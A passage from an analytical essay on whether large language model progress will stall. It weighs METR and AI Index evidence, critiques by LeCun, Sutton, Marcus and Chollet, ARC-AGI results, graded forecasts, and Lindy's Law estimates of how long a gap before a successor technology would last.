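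One reason for caution is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

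The result also depends on models that the public can't test. The blogger Zvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress no faster afterward than before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes much further than the report and notes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One year of faster growth at one company is weak evidence that the acceleration will compound. But even by METR's lowest estimate, progress sped up to 1.3 times the earlier rate.

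### Scaling constraints and rising scores

Five days after METR's report, a panel of experts reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that puts the same questions to a new panel every five years. The report credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that scaling is running into limits of data and compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 12 panel members think new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. They expect the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

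Stanford's other regular survey, the AI Index, had said in April that capability was accelerating and not plateauing, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. The two surveys don't conflict, because AI100 gives an expert judgement about the inputs to training, while the AI Index compiles results. A company can run short of training text and still raise its models' scores by other means, which is roughly what happened after GPT-4.5. The AI100 panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented.

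The AI Index also has weaknesses as evidence. One of its most striking results is that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that had never seen the problems should have had trouble scoring far above 84%, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of them in training. Other gains look sounder. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical computer work, rose from 20% to 77% in about a year. Robots still managed only 12% of household tasks, so "not plateauing" applies only to some abilities.

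AI100 and METR do disagree on one point. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It added that it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. METR had the better view of one rich company, while AI100 had a broader view of the field. They may also disagree less than they seem to, because a constraint can make each gain more expensive long before it prevents the next one. In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, already described shortages of memory chips as a limit on how fast AI could scale (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

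### A new approach or an extension?

If reasoning models are a new approach, 2024 is an excellent precedent for the claim that a successor appears when it is needed. If they are LLMs with an additional stage of training, 2024 is less reassuring, because it shows that one approach could be improved further than people thought.

Most of the technical evidence suggests that reasoning models are an extension of the earlier approach. They use the same transformer and the same pretraining, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, which can reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving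 it at least once in 256. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With enough attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems, which suggests that the training had mostly made good answers more frequent and had lost some unusual ones.

Researchers at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025), which trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks. The model solved some problems that the original never solved in many attempts, so the limit that Yue and colleagues found may apply to short training and not to reinforcement learning in general. Solving a problem nearly every time instead of once in 100 tries is also a large practical improvement, because users won't read 100 answers to find the good one.

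The closest earlier case is probably speech recognition in 2009, when researchers kept most of the old program and replaced the part that had stopped improving. With LLMs too, the new part was working before most people noticed problems with the old one, so there was no gap between them. But researchers didn't have to replace LLMs themselves, so the episode only shows what happens when one way of improving them becomes too expensive. It doesn't show how long the field would wait for a replacement if LLMs can't reach AGI, as some researchers believe.

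### The cost of thinking longer

Ord argues that progress will soon slow because reasoning models owe their gains to using more compute for each answer. Pretraining uses compute once to improve every later answer, whereas letting a model think longer uses extra compute every time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared ordinary models with reasoning models built on them and attributed most of the improvement to longer answers rather than to better reasoning at a given length. The extra compute can be very large. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much compute.

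His second argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concerns reinforcement learning itself. He read the slopes off OpenAI's charts for o1 and found that the score rose about half as much with each tenfold increase in training as with each tenfold increase in thinking time. A gain that takes 100 times the thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times the training. That was practical while reinforcement learning used a small share of the total compute. Once a company has raised it from one unit of compute to 100, to match pretraining, the next tenfold increase takes another 900 units, as it would for pretraining.

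Ord also points out that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write 10,000 pieces of text and then receive a single verdict, right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every piece. Counting corrections probably exaggerates this inefficiency, because much of what a model learns from ordinary text concerns phrasing, while the verdict is about whether it solved the problem.

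Epoch AI's work supports part of this and weakens the rest. In May 2025, Epoch wrote that the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every few months. It said this could not continue for much more than a year, because reinforcement learning would catch up with the total compute available and could then grow only as fast as that total. Epoch also found that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions were getting about five times longer each year.

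Epoch AI found, however, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of about 50. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $12 in two years. Ord's point about paying for every answer still holds for the newest models, because their makers keep spending the savings on longer reasoning. But it implies a delay of a year or two between the first demonstration of an ability and its everyday use, rather than a stall.

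Ord's argument about training is the stronger one, because companies can scale up reinforcement learning from almost nothing only once. By Epoch AI's estimate, that increase should have ended by about mid-2026, yet the Capabilities Index was still climbing at its usual rate in September. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

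## Are large language models a dead end?

Ord expects LLMs to improve more slowly. Several well-known researchers go further and argue that LLMs can never match human intelligence. In January 2026 Yann LeCun told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026). Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and François Chollet also doubt LLMs, for different reasons.

People who discuss these doubts often run together three claims:

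1. LLMs will stop improving.
2. LLMs will not reach AGI.
3. A different approach will supersede LLMs.

Calling LLMs a dead end could mean that they will stop improving, that they will never reach AGI, or that something better will replace them. None of these implies the others. The cost of a calculation was falling by more than 40% a year when the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, so a successor can replace a technology that is still improving. LLMs could also improve for decades without reaching AGI, or reach it and then be replaced.

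Only the claim that LLMs will stop improving predicts a stall, and it has the least evidence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the sceptics and their alternatives, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This is one blogger's account of a very large claim, but he adds that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A week later, in *AI #197*, he found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, though one mixed release doesn't amount to a stall.

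### Does text leave out too much of the world?

LeCun's goal is human-level intelligence, which for him includes coping with the physical world. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, contains his best-known argument that text can't get a machine there. An LLM trains on about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second:

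$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, a small child has seen more than 50 times as much data as an LLM is trained on. LeCun adds that people rarely write down what every toddler knows, such as how objects fall, so more text wouldn't supply that knowledge.

Lex Fridman, LeCun's interviewer, replied that text is far more compressed than sight, and that a machine could work out gravity from many jokes about dropped cups. Fridman has a point about compression, since a child looking at a kitchen wall receives millions of bytes a second that are almost identical to those of the second before. Children who are blind from birth also learn to reason about the world, although LeCun could answer that, by his estimate, touch carries about as much data as sight. The comparison shows that children don't learn mainly from text, but not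 how much a machine can learn from it.

LeCun said that he and his colleagues at Meta had tried what seems the obvious remedy, training on video, for ten years with little success. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, a program may predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet.

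LeCun therefore proposes a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One part of the network turns a complete picture into a short list of numbers and does the same for a damaged copy. Another part learns to predict the complete picture's list from the damaged copy's list, so the network never has to reproduce the carpet. He wants to use such networks to build a world model, which he defined in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A robot could then test its plans in the model before moving. LeCun has a financial interest in this approach as executive chairman of a company that has raised over $1 billion to develop it.

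The evidence on physical skills favours LeCun so far. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, whereas an LLM that has read every book about driving still can't drive. Waymo's self-driving software, which isn't an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The AI Index also found that robots still fail at most household tasks.

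But a system could fail at all of this and still count as AGI in the sense of matching people across most intellectual tasks. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind said that LLMs can solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that he saw no sign that they had stopped improving. LeCun granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form but denied that they understand physical reality. Both can be right, because LeCun was talking about a wider goal than the intellectual tasks Brown described.

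### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's other main argument is mathematical and would apply even to tasks made entirely of text. LLMs are autoregressive, which is the technical term for writing one token at a time. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 500-step answer is correct with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that probability to 61%, but it falls below 1% again for a 5,000-step answer. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides gave this formula with the words "assuming independence of errors". He told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption".

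The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. The last matters most. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong notices and corrects its mistake with probability $r$ at each later step. The probability that it is on course after $n$ steps is then

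$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 20%, the language model has a 95% chance of being on course after 500 steps, and the chance stays there however long the answer gets. But if $r$ is only 0.1%, the chance is under 10%, so corrections have to be fairly common. The formula also counts a final answer as correct even if there were mistakes along the way, which suits a mathematics problem better than a bank transfer.

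Another reply is that most tokens hardly affect whether an answer is correct. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of a text, while local grammar and context determine the rest. If 45 of 500 tokens are decisive and each of those has an error rate of 1%, the answer is correct 64% of the time. But if the decisive share stays at 9% as texts get longer, accuracy still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were decisive. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the decisive share falls as texts get longer. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

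The experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best ordinary model tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

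These models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because their error rate rose as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the more new ones the model made. An LLM learns to continue a text in the style in which it began, and a text that begins with many mistakes probably goes on to contain more. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. In a version of the test that required many steps in one go, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps before its success rate fell below half, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

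Under LeCun's assumptions, the number of steps $H$ that a model completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps. So the same formula that LeCun used to argue that LLMs are doomed also implies that a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives him more support. On several long, repetitive tasks, models lost accuracy in the pattern expected if small random errors were building up. One task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had full instructions but still went wrong as the number of moves grew. The paper presents this as evidence that the models could reason but made occasional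 slips, though such slips are still a problem for anyone who needs a thousand correct steps.

Engineers can deal with such slips from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to an LLM and asked again until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

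$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is 99% reliable and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. That gives a 99% chance of a perfect game and takes just over four votes a move. The system did solve the whole puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that weren't trained to reason.

Somebody had to divide the puzzle into steps first, and a short ordinary program could have solved it. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. Even so, the million correct moves show that errors need not compound in systems built on LLMs. Compounding errors are a serious problem mainly in work where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one.

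### Can a machine learn enough by imitation?

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, argues that an LLM learns what a person would say next, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen next. He says such a system also needs a goal, because without one there is no right or wrong answer to learn from. He thinks LLMs will fail to learn continually from experience, as a squirrel does throughout its life.

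In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of someone starting a job, who has to learn how the company works and what its clients like. Sutton replied that nobody could teach all of that in advance, because the world is too big. An LLM's connection strengths normally stay fixed once its makers release it, so if a client reacts unexpectedly, the model may respond sensibly, but nothing in it changes for next time.

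Patel also raised the usual objections with Sutton. He argued that LLMs could pursue a goal, because they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. They could also, partway through a problem, abandon an approach that wasn't working and start again. In his view, imitating people gives a model a reasonable starting point from which to learn by experience.

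Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation than to finding out how the world works. He also thinks history counts against the starting point. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that rely on human knowledge work well at first but then lose to general methods that make better use of computing power. For instance, AlphaGo learned from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo.

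AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than it looks. A Go program can play millions of games quickly, and even two players who move at random produce a winner. Random attempts to write a legal contract would never succeed, so they would give the learner nothing to build on. DeepSeek's training method has the same limitation because it needs an occasional right answer, and imitation supplies the first ones. Sutton's point about goals also fits pretraining much better than the reasoning models that followed.

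His point about learning on the job is harder to answer. Retraining a neural network on new material can damage what it knew before, because the same connection strengths store both. Companies mostly avoid the problem by letting the model keep notes or read a long record of earlier work, which helps with one project but doesn't change the model itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about a company the two have founded, Sutton calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable" and puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is a milder verdict than a dead end, since LLMs might well survive as a component of something else.

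Patel later replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast, comparing LLMs to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a wrong turn for civilisation. He expects LLMs to reach AGI and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. He therefore agrees with Sutton that something else will supersede LLMs, and disagrees only about whether LLMs will reach AGI first.

### Are LLMs unreliable outside their training data?

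Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but stumble on others. In one of his examples, a Tesla driving itself failed to recognise a man holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. In another, OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a story about a person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

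Marcus thinks deep learning won't produce AI that people can trust when mistakes have serious consequences. He doubted that scaling would help, for two reasons. The scaling laws of 2020 measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as understanding them. They are also only observed trends, like Moore's law, and might not last.

Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbols, the basis of ordinary software. The rule $x = y + 2$ works for any value of $y$, including numbers the computer has never processed, because it doesn't depend on resemblance to earlier cases. Marcus pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, an old computer game that creates a new dungeon each time. The best program built on symbols outscored the best neural network by about three to one.

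LLMs are still unreliable in the way he described. In about 2024, for example, ChatGPT got Haigh's altered puzzles about a game show wrong. But the essay suggested a year before GPT-4 came out that deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns, and the main capability indexes have risen ever since.

Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs also have some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that was tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025. It solved 13% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with a neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 32% on the contest's leaderboard, more than either did alone. The paper doesn't recommend a return to purely symbolic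 methods.

LLMs also use symbols when they write and run a program to get an answer. Marcus can fairly call that a hybrid, but it came about without a new architecture because the LLM writes the symbols itself.

### Chollet's tests of learning

François Chollet, a software engineer who worked at Google for many years, distinguishes skill from intelligence. Practice or memorised examples can produce great skill at a task, but he defines intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. A high score on a law exam is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in a model that has read thousands of law exams.

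In 2019 François Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that memorised answers would not help. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and the best models had reached 98% by 2026. Reasoning models scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, when it came out in March 2025.

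Unlike the older puzzles, the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, requires an AI agent to adapt to an unfamiliar interactive environment, according to the *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The agent explores a new game without instructions, works out the rules and the aim, and plans its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of these games. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

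In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different results on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize reports both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between requests | notes that the model chooses to keep | the model's hidden reasoning, with long records compressed |
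| Astra's score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $26,000 | $19,000 |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol had used the standard harness, and that TNW's own launch report made the same mistake. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Using the adapter to keep track of what it had already worked out helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

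A sceptic can credit this result to the adapter, although the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It gives the model something closer to ordinary working memory, which people use to remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while the standard harness handicaps the model by making it rely on its notes. The adapter doesn't provide the lasting learning that Sutton has in mind, because the model's connection strengths stay the same.

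Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Astra could evidently predict the outcome of its actions, at least in small games, which LeCun had said in April almost no agent could do. It did so using the kind of symbols that Marcus had recommended.

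These results are strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what they have practised. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many simulated games like them. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning still makes sense, but the gap between people and the best LLMs is now small on all three of his tests.

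### What most researchers doubted in 2025

The survey that sceptics cite most often accompanied a report on the future of AI, published in March 2025 by the AI association AAAI (AAAI, 2025). The association's president had asked 24 experienced researchers to write the report. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the number of participants as 475.

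The headline about language models is narrower than the question, which was about scaling up all current approaches. Someone could have answered "unlikely" because they expected LLMs to reach AGI with a new kind of training, or because they expected scaling to work for another ten years and then fall short. The 76% is therefore evidence about whether LLMs will reach AGI through scaling alone, but hardly any evidence about whether they will stall.

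The panel named the abilities it thought were missing: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Planning has improved a great deal since then, judging by METR's time horizons. LLMs still can't learn continually, and robots remain poor at housework. Many respondents might answer differently today, depending on how much they think the remaining gaps matter.

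Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to join the doubters in March 2026, when he said he would bet that an undiscovered architecture would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual neural networks for language before 2017, read a text one word at a time. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

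The title goes further than the words Marcus quotes. Altman predicted that a better architecture would supersede the transformer. In the quoted passage, he didn't say that AGI depends on a new architecture or that LLMs had stopped improving. The transformer replaced LSTMs without ending the use of neural networks to predict text, so its own replacement might still be an LLM. Still, Altman's remark is more credible because he raises money to scale up transformers and has little reason to say that something much better exists.

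Marcus adds that he always said scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". That is true by most definitions. But someone who expected scaling to produce AGI in 2030 would also expect not to have it in 2026, so its absence is not yet evidence for either view.

### Which predictions came true?

Forecasts that events can contradict are a better test than general doubts. The table grades some of these forecasts against the state of AI in late 2026. It includes two by optimists, because they get dates wrong too.

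| Forecaster and date | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so stop training them | By 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist, according to Marcus | Wrong on the date |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | Capability kept rising, though larger pretraining runs disappointed in 2024 | Mostly wrong, and too early where right |
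| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling alone won't make LLMs trustworthy | GPT-4.5 got far more facts right than GPT-4o but still missed 37% of short factual questions | Mostly right |
| LeCun, March 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will appear within a few years | OpenAI showed o1 six months later | Right |
| LeCun, March 2024 | Those systems will be built very differently from autoregressive LLMs | Reasoning models are autoregressive LLMs with more training | Wrong |
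| LeCun, March 2024 | LLMs of the current type won't master the physical world | Robots managed 12% of household tasks in 2026 | Right so far |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No agreed AGI, and Altman now expects a better architecture | Open |
| LeCun, April 2026 | No human-level AI within five years | The deadline is April 2031 | Open |

LeCun's mistake about reasoning models is the most instructive. He told Fridman that an LLM reasons only in a primitive way because it does the same amount of calculation for every token, whether the question is easy or impossible. He also noted that the total calculation grows with the number of tokens in the answer, and reasoning models get around the weakness by generating more tokens. LeCun had identified a real weakness, but he assumed that fixing it would need a new design.

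Marcus and LeCun have done best when they named something LLMs lacked, such as reliability or physical skill, and worse when they predicted how long the gap would last or what it would take to close it. Henderson found much the same with optical lithography, where the experts had the right equation but were off by decades on the date. The table can't show who is the better forecaster in general, because it lists only eight forecasts and famous forecasts are more likely to be bold.

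Some of the strongest claims can't be tested because they don't include a date. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, but in the 2025 interview he didn't say when. If this happens in 2028, LLMs will have led the field only briefly, but if it takes until 2060, they may have reached AGI long before then.

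## How long would a stall last, judging by past ones?

Past gaps in computing lasted anywhere from one year to nearly forty.

| What people measured | Progress stopped or slowed | A successor took over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a calculation since 1945 | – | – | none |
| Chess ratings | – | – | none |
| Capability of the best LLMs, 2024 | – | – | none |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 2011 | 2012 | 1 year |
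| Finding objects (VOC) | 2010 | 2013 | 2–3 years |
| Go, second plateau | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| English–German translation | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years |
| Transcribing phone conversations | 2001 | about 2010 | about 10 years |
| Go, first plateau | 1990s | 2006 | perhaps 10 years |
| Training networks with hidden units | about 1965 | 1986 | about 20 years |
| General machine translation | 1966 | late 1980s | over 20 years |
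| Speed of a single processor | about 2004 | not yet | 22 years so far |
| Everyday knowledge (Cyc) | after 1983 | about 2022 | under 40 years |

Two of the long gaps are especially rough estimates. IBM began its statistical work on translation only in the late 1980s, so "over 20 years" is a minimum. Nobody can say when Cyc stopped improving, so the gap for everyday knowledge is counted from the start of that project, which makes forty years a maximum.

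The median of the ten gaps is about ten years. If the three trends that never paused count as gaps of zero, the median falls to three years, though those trends are little evidence of how long a stall lasts once it has begun. If we instead leave them out and count the five gaps that neural networks ended between 2010 and 2016 as one case, the median of the resulting six cases is about twenty years. The same history can therefore support a forecast of three, ten or twenty years.

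None of the gaps ended between the fourth year and the ninth. Either a successor was nearly ready when the old method slowed down, or the gap lasted about a decade or longer.

### A forecast from age alone

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten avoids choosing among these cases by using only the time since the last advance as large as the one AGI is supposed to need.

The reasoning behind the rule, Lindy's Law, goes like this. Suppose that today is a random moment in the wait between two advances. The part of the wait that has already passed, as a fraction $X$ of the whole, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If that part is $a$ years long, the remaining wait is $a/X - a$. This is longer than $t$ years exactly when $X$ is less than $a/(a+t)$, so

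$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The median wait is therefore $a$ years, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is $a/3$ years or less. The table applies this to the two advances Alexander uses as yardsticks (the transformer and deep learning), a smaller advance, and an older one.

| Last advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
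|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |

Alexander stresses the 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance comes within three to five years, which he points out is about how long people who expect LLMs to suffice think AGI will take. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the need for a new approach puts AGI safely out of reach. But the same rule also gives a 25% chance that the advance takes more than 27 years. Very long waits are likely enough that the distribution has no finite average, which makes the expected losses from a delay awkward to calculate.

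His choice of landmarks matters less than it seems to, because the formula uses only one date. He leaves out backpropagation, for example, but adding it would split the 43-year wait before deep learning into waits of 19 and 24 years without changing either of his estimates. The answer depends instead on how big an advance AGI needs. The median wait is two years if another step like reasoning models would be enough, and forty if the field needs an idea as basic as a way to train hidden units. Sceptics and optimists disagree about how big the advance must be, and Lindy's Law can't settle that.

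Landmarks are also easier to recognise in hindsight. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. If an equally important paper came out in 2023, most people might not have noticed it yet, and the successor to LLMs would already have been invented. This favours Alexander, though we would still be waiting for the successor to overtake LLMs.

### What the rule assumes

Physicists know the formula as Gott's rule. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and told a friend there was a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years later, as Gott recounted in New Scientist. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) sets out the logic. Gott later tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared. For 94.55% of them, the rest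 of their time in office fell within the rule's 95% range, with one case still undecided, according to his *Space Longevity*.

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) why that isn't strong confirmation. In any large group picked without regard to age, about half the members are in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that a member of known age has a 50% chance of reaching twice that age. To illustrate this, in 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008,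 before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

Alexander's landmarks have the same problem. During the 43 years between the multi-layer network and deep learning, the rule's median forecast would have been too early for the first half of the wait and too late for the second. In 2009, just before the breakthrough, the rule would have put the chance of one within a year at 1 in 43. The median forecast would split evenly in this way over any wait, however long, so a good average record doesn't show whether the rule works in 2026.

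Caves shows that the rule does hold for a known age under the assumption that half of all waits that reach any given length go on to reach twice that length. This is reasonable when nobody knows of a typical length, but dogs and most human institutions have typical lifespans. The ten gaps fit the assumption loosely. Six reached ten years, four of those reached about twenty, and none has yet reached forty.

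Alexander accepts the condition in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another 2026 essay, where he writes that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend, and that Lindy's Law is the default when we truly don't know. In his example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign when one last erupted. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, it doesn't. Toby Ord has also defended the rule. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien civilisations might emit signals, cites his finding that many different mechanisms produce the pattern, which makes it a useful guide when little is known about lifespans.

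But AI researchers know more than that visitor, because they have a record of earlier waits. Such a record can change the estimate a lot, as an example from baseball shows. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone a century without winning the World Series, so Gott's rule gave them an even chance of waiting about another century. Caves calculated that if all 30 clubs had an equal chance each year, the probability of another 99 years without a win was only 3.5%, and the Cubs won in 2016.

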